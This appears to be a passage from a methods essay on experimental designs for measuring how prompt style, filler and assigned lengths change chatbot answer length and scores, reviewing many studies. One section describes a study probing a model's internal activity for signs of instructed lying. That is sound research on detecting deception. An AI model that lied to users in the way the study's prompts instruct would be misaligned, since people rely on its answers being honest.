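| Engagement-seeking | 76.9 | 69.8 | 57.5 |
| Hyperpolite | 69.9 | 67.9 | 53.0 |
| Impolite | 66.2 | 63.2 | 44.4 |
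| Polite and engaged | 50.2 | 53.2 | 38.3 |
| Hyperefficient | 42.6 | 42.8 | 30.3 |

The paper is inconsistent about the length of replies to impolite users. According to one summary, they typically get shorter replies than polite and engaged users, but in the table their replies are longer on all three models, and the abstract describes the replies as verbose. The table is presumably right.

These comparisons are less tightly matched than rewritten pairs. A cook could ask up to two questions about each step or move straight on, and words are counted per step. An engagement-seeking cook who asks two questions would get more words than a hyperefficient one who types "next", even if the assistant's replies to any given question were equally long. Prompt length also differed between the styles. Elsweiler and colleagues did find that the extra words added relatively little information. Going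 from the hyperefficient to the engagement-seeking style raised the word count by 63% to 89%, but the number of separate pieces of information by only 21% to 38%.

Comparing the three experiments gives the following picture for polite prompts. For the cooking dialogues, "polite" means the polite and engaged style.

| Polite prompts compared with | WildChat requests | Exam questions | Cooking dialogues |
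|---|---|---|---|
| Plain or curt prompts | 2.5% shorter | 3% to 80% longer | 18% to 26% longer |
| Rude prompts | not tested | 14% to 33% longer | 14% to 24% shorter |

All three experiments found that style affects length, and the two that tested several models found an effect on each, though its size varied considerably. They disagree on whether politeness makes answers longer or shorter. In the exam questions and the cooking dialogues, answers were shortest after prompts that push for speed or brevity, namely the rude opening (on three of four models) and the hyperefficient style (on all three). The WildChat rewrites, which were meant to leave the request itself unchanged, show a much smaller effect. This pattern is consistent with most of the large differences coming from what the prompt asks for and courtesy itself making only a small difference, but it doesn't prove this, because the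 experiments also used different models and tasks.

Earlier work doesn't settle whether polite prompts get longer or shorter responses. Elsweiler and colleagues cite *Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024) for the finding that polite prompts tend to get longer responses across tasks and languages. That study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in English, Chinese and Japanese, and checked the tone of its prompts more carefully than most. Native speakers refined the prompts in each language, and others ranked them by politeness in a questionnaire. Such a check can show that people notice the intended difference in tone, but it can't rule out that they notice other differences too.

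Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, mention another study in which ChatGPT gave shorter and less positive answers to impolite prompts. Their own experiment scored 22,500 answers from five models on quality instead of length. Courteous or direct prompts did best in English, deferential and indirect ones in Hindi, and assertive ones in Spanish, so an effect of politeness in English may not carry over to other languages. Longer answers are likely to score higher on depth and lower on conciseness, and the quality score includes both, so a change in length might not show in the total.

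### Changing two features at once

When two features might depend on each other, an experimenter can test every combination of them. This is called a *factorial design*. Nguyen and colleagues, whose comparison of English and Norwegian answers came up earlier, used one with two prompt languages and two answer languages. The average lengths in words were:

| | English answer | Norwegian answer |
|---|---|---|
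| English prompt | 427.8 | 203.8 |
| Norwegian prompt | 268.2 | 344.6 |

Asking for a Norwegian answer shortens it by 224.0 words if the prompt is in English, but lengthens it by 76.4 words if the prompt is in Norwegian. The effect of one feature depends on the other, which is what statisticians call an *interaction*. Its size is the difference between the two effects:

(344.6 − 268.2) − (203.8 − 427.8) = 300.4 words.

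The researchers' statistical model gives 300.7 on a slightly larger set of answers. It also accounts for some questions getting longer answers than others under every condition, something the standard error in the politeness study apparently did not do.

Switching the prompt from English to Norwegian shortens English answers by 37% and lengthens Norwegian ones by 69%. Each comparison stays within one answer language, so differences in how the two languages form words don't distort it. Averaging over both answer languages would hide these effects because they nearly cancel out. English prompts got 315.8 words on average and Norwegian ones 306.4, a difference of only 9.4 words.

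Answers were shorter in the two conditions where the model had to answer in a different language from the question. These were also the only conditions where the prompt began with an instruction, either "answer in Norwegian:" or its Norwegian equivalent for English. In the other two, the prompt contained only the question. The interaction could therefore come from the change of language, the instruction, or both. A short command at the start might make a model treat the question as a task to finish quickly.

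Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this confound in an appendix, although elsewhere they describe the comparisons within one answer language as free of confounding. An easy fix is to put an instruction in all four cells, including "answer in English:" before an English question. Output caps are a smaller concern. More than half of the apparently truncated answers were Norwegian answers to Norwegian prompts, so the average length for that cell is probably too low and the true interaction somewhat larger.

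The models also differed in ways the pooled figures don't show. With English prompts, GPT-4o's answers shrank by 71%, from 542.5 words in English to 157.1 in Norwegian. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers, which were short to begin with, shrank by 26%.

The flattery experiment could use the same layout. A researcher could test prompts with and without flattery, each with and without a request for a brief answer, to see whether flattery still lengthens the reply when the user asks for a short one.

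### The offer of a tip

In a well-known early test of this kind, run informally in late 2023, the programmer Theia Vogel asked ChatGPT for some code and added one of three sentences about tipping. The sentences were "I won't tip, by the way" and an offer of either $20 or $200 "for a perfect solution!" (Mauran, *ChatGPT gives longer responses if you 'tip it $200'*). Vogel ran each version five times. Search Engine Journal's *Research Shows That Offering Tips To ChatGPT Improves Responses* calls the test unscientific and reports that answers were 2% shorter than the baseline with the no-tip sentence, 6% longer with the $20 offer and 11% longer with the $200 offer.

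The two tip offers differ by a single zero, so prompt length can't plausibly explain the gap between 6% and 11%. Comparisons with the baseline are weaker because it had no extra sentence. The refusal to tip is a partial control, since it also lengthened the prompt and the answers didn't get longer. But it is shorter than the offers and doesn't mention a perfect solution, and asking for perfection could lengthen the code even without a tip. A better control would ask for a perfect solution without offering a tip.

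Five answers per version are also too few. If the length of ChatGPT's answers to this request varied with a standard deviation of 15% of the average, the difference between two averages of five would have a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points. Both the 11% increase and the gap between the two offers could then easily be due to chance.

A 2024 follow-up asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for stories of exactly 200 characters and added various tips and threats, with 100 stories for each single incentive. Most incentives made no statistically significant difference to the distribution of lengths, and its author called the evidence inconclusive. Because the prompt set a target, the experiment tested whether a tip helps a model hit a given length, not whether it makes the model write more when the length is left open.

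## Experiments that add filler or placebo text

Rewriting a request works best for features that take only a few words, such as "please". The original request has no plain equivalent of a longer feature, such as 40 tokens of flattery. The researcher can instead lengthen the plain request with *filler*, such as a row of periods or a repeated neutral word, or with *placebo text*. Placebo text is meaningful and resembles the tested text in length and form, but leaves out the content being tested.

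### The four-arm design

Suppose a researcher tests flattery on a request for advice about insulating a loft. The plain request is 20 tokens long and gets an answer of 300 tokens on average. With 40 tokens of flattery added, the average is 360. With 40 tokens of filler added instead, it is 340. The gap between the first two averages then splits into two parts:

360 − 300 = (340 − 300) + (360 − 340) = 40 + 20.

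So 40 of the 60 extra tokens come from adding text, regardless of its content, and the other 20 come from the flattery. Without the padded prompt, the researcher would have reported a flattery effect of 60 tokens instead of 20.

Researchers call each version of the prompt an *arm*, and this experiment has three. The fourth is a flattering prompt that is as short as the plain one. For example, the plain request might open with "Hello, I have a question", and the flattering one with a compliment of the same length. If the short flattering prompt gets 325 tokens, the results are:

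| Prompt length | No flattery | Flattery | Effect of flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 300 | 325 | +25 |
| 60 tokens | 340 | 360 | +20 |
| Effect of length | +40 | +35 | |

The fourth arm shows whether flattery has a similar effect in short and long prompts, and here it does. If the short flattering prompt had instead got answers of 300 tokens, the same as the short plain one, the researcher would have to explain why flattery adds 20 tokens only in the long prompt. Perhaps it takes more than one compliment to have an effect. Or perhaps the filler shortens answers slightly, and any sensible text of 40 tokens would have got answers of 360 tokens.

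The long flattering prompt in this example also contains more praise than the short one, so the bottom row mixes the effects of length and extra praise. To separate them, the researcher can create the long flattering prompt by adding the 40 tokens of filler to the short one. Both long prompts then contain the same filler, and both flattering prompts contain the same compliment.

A fourth arm also makes the estimate of flattery's average effect more precise. Suppose the lengths of the answers to each prompt have a standard deviation of 50 tokens and the researcher collects 50 answers per arm. Each effect of flattery then has a standard error of 10 tokens, so the +20 in long prompts is only two standard errors from zero. The average of the two effects is 22.5 tokens, with a standard error of about 7. The difference between them has a standard error of about 14, so the researcher couldn't distinguish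 the 5-token difference in the table from chance.

### Periods as filler

A chatbot's model usually processes a prompt from left to right, so tokens near the start can't take account of what comes later. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tried to remedy this by including the whole prompt twice, so that every token in the second copy could draw on the complete first copy.

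They tested seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek on seven benchmarks. They ran three of the benchmarks with the answer options both before and after the question, which makes 70 combinations. Repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of them and significantly reduced it in none. Their threshold for significance was lenient (*p* < 0.1), but chance would produce only about seven significant results in 70 tests, counting both improvements and losses. In one test, the model had to find the 25th name in a list of 50, and repetition raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite from 21.33% to 97.33%.

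Repeating a prompt doubles its length, so the extra length might have caused the gains in accuracy. To check this, Leviathan and colleagues added periods to the original prompt until it was as long as the repeated one, followed by the instruction "Ignore these periods (they are irrelevant) and answer the above question". Padding did not improve accuracy. This is good evidence that the gains came from repeating the question rather than from length alone, although the padded prompt also had an extra instruction and a long row of punctuation.

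The researchers also recorded the average and median length of the outputs. Including the prompt two or three times did not increase either measure on any model or benchmark, which suggests that longer prompts do not always lead to longer answers.

Many of these tasks left little room for longer answers, however. The model had to answer the multiple-choice questions with a single letter in a fixed sentence, and the list task with a name. Such answers stay short however long the prompt is. The runs in which the models had to think step by step are more informative because their outputs were far longer, and repetition didn't lengthen those either.

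Even this result doesn't rule out an effect of prompt length. Leviathan and colleagues point out that step-by-step reasoning often starts by restating parts of the question. A model that has read the question twice may skip this step, which could offset any tokens it adds because the prompt is longer. The tasks also have definite answers, so the result may not apply to an open request such as the one about insulating a loft.

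### Placebos made of ordinary text

A row of periods differs from 40 tokens of flattery in many ways besides the missing praise, such as having no grammar or meaning. Several studies have therefore used controls that read like normal prompts. The next three measured accuracy, solved tasks or internal activity rather than answer length, but researchers could build controls for answer length in the same ways.

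Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, asked models which of two replies in an online debate had changed the original poster's mind. They used a separate prompt for each of six persuasion strategies, such as attacking someone's reputation or oversimplifying a problem. For each strategy, the model analyses both replies with that strategy in mind and scores each from 1 to 10. The reply with the higher average score is the predicted winner.

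These prompts are longer than a general request to assess how persuasive a reply is. For the control, the researchers wrote a general prompt longer than the average strategy prompt, and GPT-5 paraphrased it five times without shortening it. None of the six versions mentions the strategies. The model scores each reply with all six and averages the results, so the control also matches the strategy prompts in number and scoring procedure. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on 807 pairs of replies, where guessing would get 50%.

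| Model | One short general prompt | Six longer general prompts | Six strategy prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 57.5 | 60.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.2 | 57.6 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 60.0 | 60.6 | 60.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.1 | 58.4 | 61.8 |

The strategy prompts did better than the longer general prompts on all four models, but on Gemini 1.5 Flash the difference is a single pair of replies. On the other three, the gaps are between 3.2 and 5.2 points, and each percentage has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Labruna and colleagues conclude that longer prompts alone don't explain their method's advantage, and the results support this, but not very strongly.

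The control was longer than the prompts it was meant to match, and the first two columns show why this matters. Making a control too long is cautious if extra length helps, because it favors the control. But going from one short general prompt to six longer ones raised Llama's accuracy by 4.0 points and lowered Gemma's by 3.6. Gemma's strategy prompts beat the longer control by 5.2 points and the short general prompt by only 1.6, so some of the 5.2-point gap may come from harm done by the control's extra wording. We can't be sure, because the number of scores in the average also rose from one to six, but matching the lengths exactly would have avoided this uncertainty.

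Because this design uses six wordings, an odd phrase in one of them matters less than it would in Kumar and Dobariya's experiment, which had only one opening for each tone.

Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used a placebo instruction in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*. In one task, a model reads 26 statements about one group of animals and 13 about another, then chooses a teammate from one group. The share of good behaviour is the same in both groups, but the models usually chose the group with more statements. A reminder to compare proportions instead of totals made this choice less common in the three open models that received it.

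The researchers used sparse autoencoders to study what the reminder changed inside these models. This tool breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can label, such as "negative behaviours". They added up each feature's activity over all the tokens. A longer prompt can raise this total just by containing more tokens, so the reminder's length was a confounder.

They controlled for length in two ways. First, they divided each total by the number of tokens, which led to similar conclusions. Second, they tested a placeholder of roughly the same length as the real reminder. The placeholder told the model to consider both groups and give a clear, properly formatted choice with a brief explanation. It had smaller or less consistent effects than the real reminder on the balance between positive and negative features. In a separate task about ambiguous events, only the real reminder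 substantially increased the activity of features related to analysis and causal reasoning.

The placeholder rules out more explanations than periods would, because it also adds an instruction. Both reminders affected features related to instructions and sentence structure, so without the placeholder, the researchers might have credited those changes to the advice about proportions. But this placeholder would be a poor control in a study of answer length, because it asks for a brief explanation. If flattery got longer answers than the placeholder did, the request for brevity might be the reason.

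*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) tested whether small code-writing models can use information about their own errors. When a program fails a test, it is common to show the model what went wrong and ask it to try again. The placebo prompt keeps the task and the surrounding instructions but replaces the facts about the error with a content-free block in the same layout. Each model had four attempts at each of 40 difficult programming tasks, and a task counted as solved if any attempt passed the visible tests.

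The models solved 10 tasks with the real error information and 12 with the placebo. İşcan doesn't conclude that the two are equally good, since the study didn't test for equivalence and had only 40 tasks. But the result gives no sign that the content of the error report helped. If a study had compared the real error report only with a bare retry, any gain from the layout or the extra text would have looked like a gain from the information.

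The placebo in the pilot removed the programming task along with the error information, leaving a generic prompt and an invented function name. A model that isn't given the task will almost always fail, so the real error report would have looked very helpful in comparison. İşcan noticed the problem during the pilot and corrected it before the main experiment. Reading a few of the finished prompts in each arm is an easy way to catch such mistakes.

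A placebo can also fail if it includes useful information, such as a function's name or a test's expected output, because the model might use it. İşcan's procedure therefore screened the prompts automatically for function names, test values and task identifiers.

The study also used mismatched content as a control. In one arm, the model received an error report from a different task. In a separate experiment, İşcan trained one version of a model on 1,964 examples that paired tasks with their real errors, and another version on the same material with the errors shuffled between tasks. The version trained on real pairs solved 8 of the 40 tasks, the same number as the untrained model, while the version trained on shuffled pairs solved 10. Mismatched text is attractive as a control because it has the same vocabulary and style as the real text and, over many prompts, the same average length. However,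 it is more likely than an empty block to mislead the model.

### Filler in place of earlier turns

In a conversation, the chatbot's own earlier replies may make up most of the prompt. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested whether these replies affect later answers. They took finished conversations in which a user had revealed a task bit by bit, and replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged". The same model then received the user's original messages again and wrote a new final answer.

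Replacing long replies with a single word also makes the conversation much shorter, and a model might do better simply because it has less to read. To control for this, the researchers added a version that repeats "Acknowledged" until each replacement has as many words as the original reply. They compared the versions on 300 conversations, ten for each combination of five models and six types of task. Of these, 264 had valid results in every version and at least one reply to replace.

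Compared with the original conversations, the short replacements raised the average task score by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the longer ones raised it by 0.068. Restoring the original length therefore made almost no difference on average, and the improvement seems to come from removing what the replies said. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two versions runs from −0.039 to 0.035, so length could still have an effect about half as large as the improvement.

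This comparison isolates length. Neither version contains the original replies, so the two versions correspond to the two plain arms in the four-arm design. The outcome was the task score, so the comparison doesn't show whether a longer conversation history leads to longer answers.

The lengths also match only approximately. Li and colleagues counted words as stretches of text between spaces, so they replaced a command written without spaces with a single "Acknowledged", even if the command took up a dozen tokens. Some of the tasks involved code and function calls, so the padded conversations may well have been shorter than the originals in tokens. The researchers acknowledge this limit and add that a long run of one repeated word is a very regular pattern that a model would rarely see in a real conversation.

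### Filler can affect the result

The calculation in the loft example assumes that filler adds only length. Two experiments show why a researcher should check this assumption.

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, looked for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. When a model reads a prompt, it represents each token as a list of numbers, and together these lists form a table with one row per token. Nyoma measured how much of this table is left over after its eight strongest patterns:

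residual rank = 1 − (sum of the 8 largest singular values) / (sum of all singular values).

A singular value measures how strong a pattern is, so a higher residual rank means that more of the activity lies outside the main patterns. Prompts that told the model to lie as part of a role-play had a higher residual rank than plain questions about the same facts, but they were also longer, and longer prompts tend to have a higher residual rank anyway.

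To control for length, Nyoma put repeated "Note:" tokens before the plain questions until they were as long as the role-play prompts. The results for 20 facts on one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, were:

| | Plain question | Instructed lie | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without filler | 0.160 | 0.238 | 1.489 |
| With filler | 0.179 | 0.238 | 1.326 |

The filler raised the plain questions' average by 0.019, closing about a quarter of the original gap of 0.078. The lie still had the higher value for all 20 facts, and Nyoma concludes that the gap is due to deception rather than length. But the lie can stay higher for every fact even when the gap shrinks considerably, so the size of the gap is a better measure of how much length matters.

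The remaining three quarters may not be due to deception either. Repeated tokens probably produce similar rows in the table, which add few new patterns, so varied text of the same length might have raised the measure further. The lying prompts also include a story and a role to play, which the padded questions lack. A closer control would use a role-play prompt of the same length in which the model answers truthfully. Residual rank differs from answer length, but the same problem can arise with any outcome that the filler itself affects.

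The meaning of added text can have a larger effect than its length. In *Thinking in a Crowd*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) added short pieces of background information to 6,828 multiple-choice science questions. For each question, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote two helpful, two irrelevant and two misleading pieces, with instructions to keep them similar in length. The helpful pieces averaged 37.1 tokens, the irrelevant ones 34.6 and the misleading ones 34.1.

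The questions went to two models that can either write out their reasoning first or reply directly. With reasoning switched on, misleading text led to much longer outputs than irrelevant or helpful text. Helpful text led to the shortest outputs even though it was slightly longer than the other texts, so prompt length doesn't explain the order. Zhao and colleagues suggest that misleading text makes the model write more as it tries to reconcile conflicting information. They show the output lengths only in a chart. These lengths probably include the reasoning, so the visible answers may have changed much less.

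Irrelevant text wasn't neutral for accuracy. The table averages the two texts of each kind and gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Added text | Qwen, direct | Qwen, reasoning | Hunyuan, direct | Hunyuan, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 96.2 | 70.1 | 83.1 |
| Helpful | 88.1 | 95.7 | 76.5 | 87.0 |
| Irrelevant | 85.5 | 94.7 | 73.0 | 82.6 |
| Misleading | 75.3 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 69.9 |

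Irrelevant text lowered Qwen's accuracy by about 1.5 points with reasoning and raised Hunyuan's by about 3 points without reasoning. With so many questions, changes of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. The irrelevant texts may have had an effect because they were still about the same subject as the questions. For example, one question is whether a sentence is an example of apostrophe or paradox, and the irrelevant text explains hyperbole. That explanation doesn't answer the question, but it could help a model with figures of speech in general, or distract it.

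A placebo for flattery could have similar side effects. If the request is about insulation, forty tokens about the user's cold, draughty house might lengthen the answer because they are relevant. Forty tokens about a football match would avoid this, but the model might comment on the match first. A control that contradicts the request would be worse, because the model might use many tokens resolving the contradiction.

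### What each control holds fixed

All of these controls make the prompt longer, but they rule out different explanations.

| Control | What it holds fixed | What it lets vary |
|---|---|---|
| Periods or a repeated word | The request and, if counted in the model's own tokens, the prompt length | The meaning, grammar and variety of the added text, and how normal the prompt looks |
| Longer paraphrases of a general instruction | The task, the topic and the use of ordinary prose | How much the prompt asks for and what it emphasises |
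| A placeholder instruction | The presence of an extra instruction and its approximate length | What the instruction asks for, which may include a brief answer |
| A content-free block in the same layout | The task, the layout and the position of the block | The vocabulary and often the exact length |
| Mismatched text from another task | The style, the vocabulary and the average length | Whether the text is relevant and whether it misleads |
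| A repeated word in place of earlier replies | The user's messages, the number of turns and the word count | The token count and how natural the conversation looks |

For the loft request, a string of periods would match the flattery in length but not in meaning. A friendly but neutral passage, such as one about how the user came across the chatbot, would also match its conversational style. That would come closer to isolating the effect of the praise, but the passage could also hint at what kind of answer the user wants.

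Running both controls shows how much the result depends on the choice of filler. Suppose that the answer is 340 tokens long when the prompt includes periods, 355 when it includes a passage of neutral conversation, and 360 when it includes flattery. Flattery then adds 20 tokens compared with periods, but only 5 compared with neutral conversation. In that case, most of the 20 tokens would come from adding conversational text of any kind rather than from the praise itself.

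## Experiments that assign the length of the answer

A length-matched control prompt still leaves the chatbot free to write answers of different lengths. To see whether flattery would still raise a judge model's score at equal length, the researcher can add the same length request to both prompts, such as "Answer in about 150 words", and then repeat the test with 300 words. Hypothetical scores out of 10 might look like this:

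| Length requested | Plain prompt | Flattering prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 7.4 | +0.6 |
| 150 words | 6.8 | 6.9 | +0.1 |
| 300 words | 7.6 | 7.7 | +0.1 |

Flattery adds 0.6 points when the model chooses its own length, but only 0.1 when both prompts ask for the same length.

The researcher must set the target lengths without looking at the prompts or answers. They can draw a target at random for each prompt, but with chatbots it is usually easier to run every prompt at every target, which also keeps the mix of tasks the same across targets.

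The analysis then groups answers by the length requested, even if the model wrote more or less. Medical researchers call this *intention-to-treat* analysis. They compare patients by the treatment they were assigned, because those who skip their pills may differ from those who take them. Similarly, an answer may run to 190 words instead of the requested 150 because the question was hard. Grouping answers by the length produced would bring back the differences that the assignment was meant to remove.

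### A Korean model that stopped giving warnings

Han used this method on an open model with 27 billion parameters after training it on 519 examples of a short, plain style of Korean. On general prompts, the median answer fell from about 1,480 characters to 152. Han meant the examples to change only the style, but the model also began to leave out investment warnings, such as the warning that investors could lose their original sum.

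Han measured this by giving the models 48 prompts about securities and using two programs, one stricter than the other, to search the answers for the required warnings. The stricter program found 27.6% of the warnings in the original model's answers and 6.1% in the retrained model's. The looser one found 36.4% and 14.0%.

After discarding the regression that over-adjusted for answer length, Han assigned the lengths in a new experiment, using a neutral instruction in the system prompt to set a target of 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters. Han sent 192 prompts at all four target lengths to three versions of the model: the original, the style-trained one, and the style-trained one after further training on warnings. For the further training, a teacher model instructed to include the warnings wrote example answers, and the style-trained model learned from 1,076 of them without seeing the instructions.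 The table shows the difference from the original model in percentage points. The top row comes from the earlier 48 prompts.

| Characters requested | Style only, loose | Style only, strict | With warning training, loose | With warning training, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −22.3 | −21.8 | +58.8 | +66.9 |
| 100 | −2.0 | −1.0 | +59.7 | +61.5 |
| 200 | +0.7 | −0.3 | +70.7 | +76.5 |
| 400 | −5.1 | −3.3 | +71.2 | +82.1 |
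| 800 | −5.3 | −4.4 | +71.7 | +81.9 |

Most of the style-trained model's 22-point gap disappears when the answer length is assigned. Han finds no statistically significant difference at 100 or 200 characters, and small but significant differences at 400 and 800.

The training on warnings has a large effect at every target, and longer answers can't explain it. At the 800-character target, the median answer was 620 characters long after this training, compared with 1,062 for the original model.

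The gap seems to have closed because the original model got worse. At 800 characters, the strict rate after the warning training was 81.9 points above the original model's. Rates can't exceed 100%, so the original model's was at most 18.1%, compared with 27.6% when it chose its own length. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of prompts. But an answer of 1,062 characters has plenty of room for a warning. The request for a particular length may therefore have made the model less likely to add anything the user hadn't asked for, as well as making the answer shorter.

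Han also cautions that the stored records for the disclosure tests aren't enough to confirm which version of the model produced which answers. A swap between the original and the style-trained model would matter most, but their answers usually differ so much in length that a swap would probably have been noticeable.

### Why sufficient length is not a proven cause

Han concludes that a short length is *sufficient* to reproduce most of the gap, but does not claim that it caused the gap in the first place. At least two accounts fit the original result:

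- Style training made the answers short, and short answers leave out warnings.
- Style training taught the model to leave out warnings and, separately, to write short answers.

On either account, the original model could leave out warnings when someone asks it for 100 characters, so we can't use its behaviour at short lengths to distinguish the two accounts.

The style-trained model's behaviour at longer lengths is more informative. If brevity was the whole cause, asking this model for 800 characters should bring its warnings back to the original model's level, whereas a gap should remain if it also learned to avoid warnings. The gap was 4 to 5 points, which suggests that brevity was the main cause, but the original model also gave few warnings at this target, so there was little room for a larger gap.

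Some of the remaining gap could also still be due to length if the style-trained model wrote less than the original at the same target. A more direct test would be to train the model on examples in the new style that are as long as its usual answers, and check whether the warnings still disappear.

### From assigned lengths to adjusted scores

Asking chatbots for answers of different lengths can also show how much a scoring system rewards longer answers. For HealthBench Professional, its 2026 benchmark of chatbots on real conversations with clinicians, OpenAI asked for answers at several levels of verbosity and estimated how scores change with length. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* draws on that method and describes its own version in full.

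Two models answered 406 clinical questions under three prompts, which asked them to interpret a report "concisely but completely", simply to interpret it, or to interpret it in detail. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median answer grew from 505.5 characters under the concise prompt to 1,904.5 under the detailed one, and Qwen3.8-Max's grew from 823.5 to 2,518.5. Scores rose with length for both models.

For each model and each of two types of question, the researchers fitted a line through the three average scores and lengths. The average slope was 0.0000575 per character, or about 0.058 points per 1,000 characters on a scale from 0 to 1. They then adjusted every answer's score with the formula

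adjusted score = score − β × (*L* − *L*₀),

where β is the slope, *L* is the length of the answer and *L*₀ is a reference length at which the adjustment is zero. For questions based on real laboratory reports, they set *L*₀ at 1,730 characters, the median for all ten models in the benchmark.

Suppose that one answer to such a question has 2,730 characters and scores 0.40, while another has 730 characters and scores 0.30. The adjusted scores are

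0.40 − 0.0000575 × (2,730 − 1,730) = 0.3425 and

0.30 − 0.0000575 × (730 − 1,730) = 0.3575.

The shorter answer now scores higher. Adjusted scores can't fall below zero, and an answer with a serious safety error scores zero whatever its length.

The adjustment didn't change the order of the ten models on the laboratory reports and changed it only slightly on simpler scenarios. There, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro fell from 0.453 to 0.407 and lost second place to Kimi-K3, which rose from 0.442 to 0.456.

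The slope varied between the models. On the simpler scenarios, it was 0.079 per 1,000 characters for DeepSeek and 0.042 for Qwen, so a single average would correct DeepSeek's scores too little and Qwen's too much. The benchmark also applied that average to eight other systems. The researchers also point out that a request for detail changes the content of an answer along with its length. If the extra text includes a test the patient needs, the answer deserves its higher score, but the formula still deducts points for the length. They therefore treat the adjusted scores as a check on the ranking rather than as the true scores.

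### Brief answers and the ranking of models

Assigned lengths can also affect comparisons between models, if some models lose accuracy by writing too much. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) ran 31 models on 1,485 benchmark problems and found 115 on which small models did better than large ones. He then tested three small and four large models on those 115 problems with three prompts: a control prompt that set no limit, a brief prompt that asked for fewer than 50 words on mathematical problems and fewer than 10 on reading comprehension, and a direct prompt that asked for the answer alone.

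With the brief prompt, the large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, and the small models' fell from 84.4% to 81.3%. The gap shrank from 44.2 points to 14.8. The direct prompt shrank it further, to 7.8 points, but lowered accuracy in both groups, so writing out some of the working seems to help. The large models' median output was 197 tokens with the control prompt, 78 with the brief one and 57 with the direct one.

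The effect on the ranking depended on the benchmark. Positive numbers in the table mean that the small models were ahead.

| Benchmark | Problems selected | Gap, control | Gap, brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 13 | +13.1 | −7.7 |
| MMLU-STEM (science) | 11 | +27.3 | −15.9 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 28 | +71.4 | +18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 29 | +56.0 | +21.6 |
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 34 | +23.5 | +24.3 |

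The order reversed on two benchmarks, but together these contribute only 24 problems. On 13 problems, a lead of 7.7 points is about one problem. The result doesn't show that the ranking on the full benchmarks would change.

The way Hakim chose the problems probably exaggerates the effect. If two equally good models make different mistakes, and we select only the problems that the first gets right and the second gets wrong, any rewording that changes their answers can only lower the first model's score and raise the second's. Some of the 26-point gain could therefore have appeared with any change to the prompt. Hakim calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound, partly because he chose large models that tended to write too much.

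Selection probably doesn't explain everything, though. The small models lost only 3 points, and the gap on BoolQ didn't shrink. Giving the same models an instruction of equal length that doesn't mention brevity would show how much of the gain comes from rewording. Running the brief prompt on all 1,485 problems would show whether large models gain from it in general.

### Stopping the reasoning at the same point

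For models that reason before they answer, a researcher can also compare two conditions after the same amount of reasoning. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) did this in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* with 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. They stopped each run after a set number of reasoning tokens, closed the reasoning and checked which option the model then gave the highest probability. If a run had already finished, they used its answer.

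One experiment instructed Qwen3-14B to reason concisely and reach a usable answer early. On MMLU-Pro, the instruction cut the median reasoning length from 1,083 to 679 tokens. With a stop at 512 tokens, accuracy rose from 59.7% to 63.5%.

Part of this gain came from finishing sooner, as the share of runs that had already ended with a correct answer rose from 18.2% to 31.9%. But the instruction also seems to have changed the reasoning, because accuracy was 2.7 points higher among pairs in which neither run had finished. With a stop at 2,048 tokens, the overall gain was 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

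Carlon and colleagues also compared the effort settings of two gpt-oss models, open reasoning models from OpenAI. They let the low- or medium-effort run finish, then stopped the high-effort run on the same question at the same length. The lower setting was 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate at that length. Checks at 512 tokens suggest most of the advantage comes from having finished, since the differences between unfinished runs were small and mixed. High effort could still be more accurate if allowed to finish.

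Comparing only unfinished runs also has a drawback, because the instruction affects whether a run has finished. After 8,192 tokens, only 18.7% of Qwen3-14B's ordinary runs on GPQA Diamond were unfinished, and those were probably on unusually hard questions. Carlon and colleagues therefore base the main comparison on all the runs and use unfinished pairs to help explain a difference. They measure accuracy after a given amount of reasoning, so the experiment provides little evidence about the length of the visible answer.

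### How well models keep to a requested length

All these designs except the forced stops rely on the model to follow a length instruction. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBENCH*, tested this ability with 360 tasks in English and Chinese, ten lengths from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese), and three kinds of request: exactly, at most or at least that length. They measured the relative error,

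length deviation = (length produced − length requested) / length requested,

and converted it into a score from 0 to 100. For exact lengths, the score is 100 × *e*^(5 × deviation) if the answer is too short and 100 × *e*^(−2 × deviation) if it is too long. An answer of 260 words to a request for 200 has a deviation of 0.3 and scores about 55. An answer of 140 words scores about 22, because the researchers consider missing text a worse fault than extra text.

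When asked for an exact length, 23 of the 26 models scored below 60, which is the score for an answer about 26% too long or 10% too short. The best model, o3-mini, scored 75.4 and missed the target length by 13% on average, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed by about 30%. Most models did reasonably well on short targets and much worse on long ones. Scores were far higher when the prompt asked for "at most" a given length, with 19 models above 90, but this doesn't show good control of length, because a 50-word answer satisfies a limit of 200 words.

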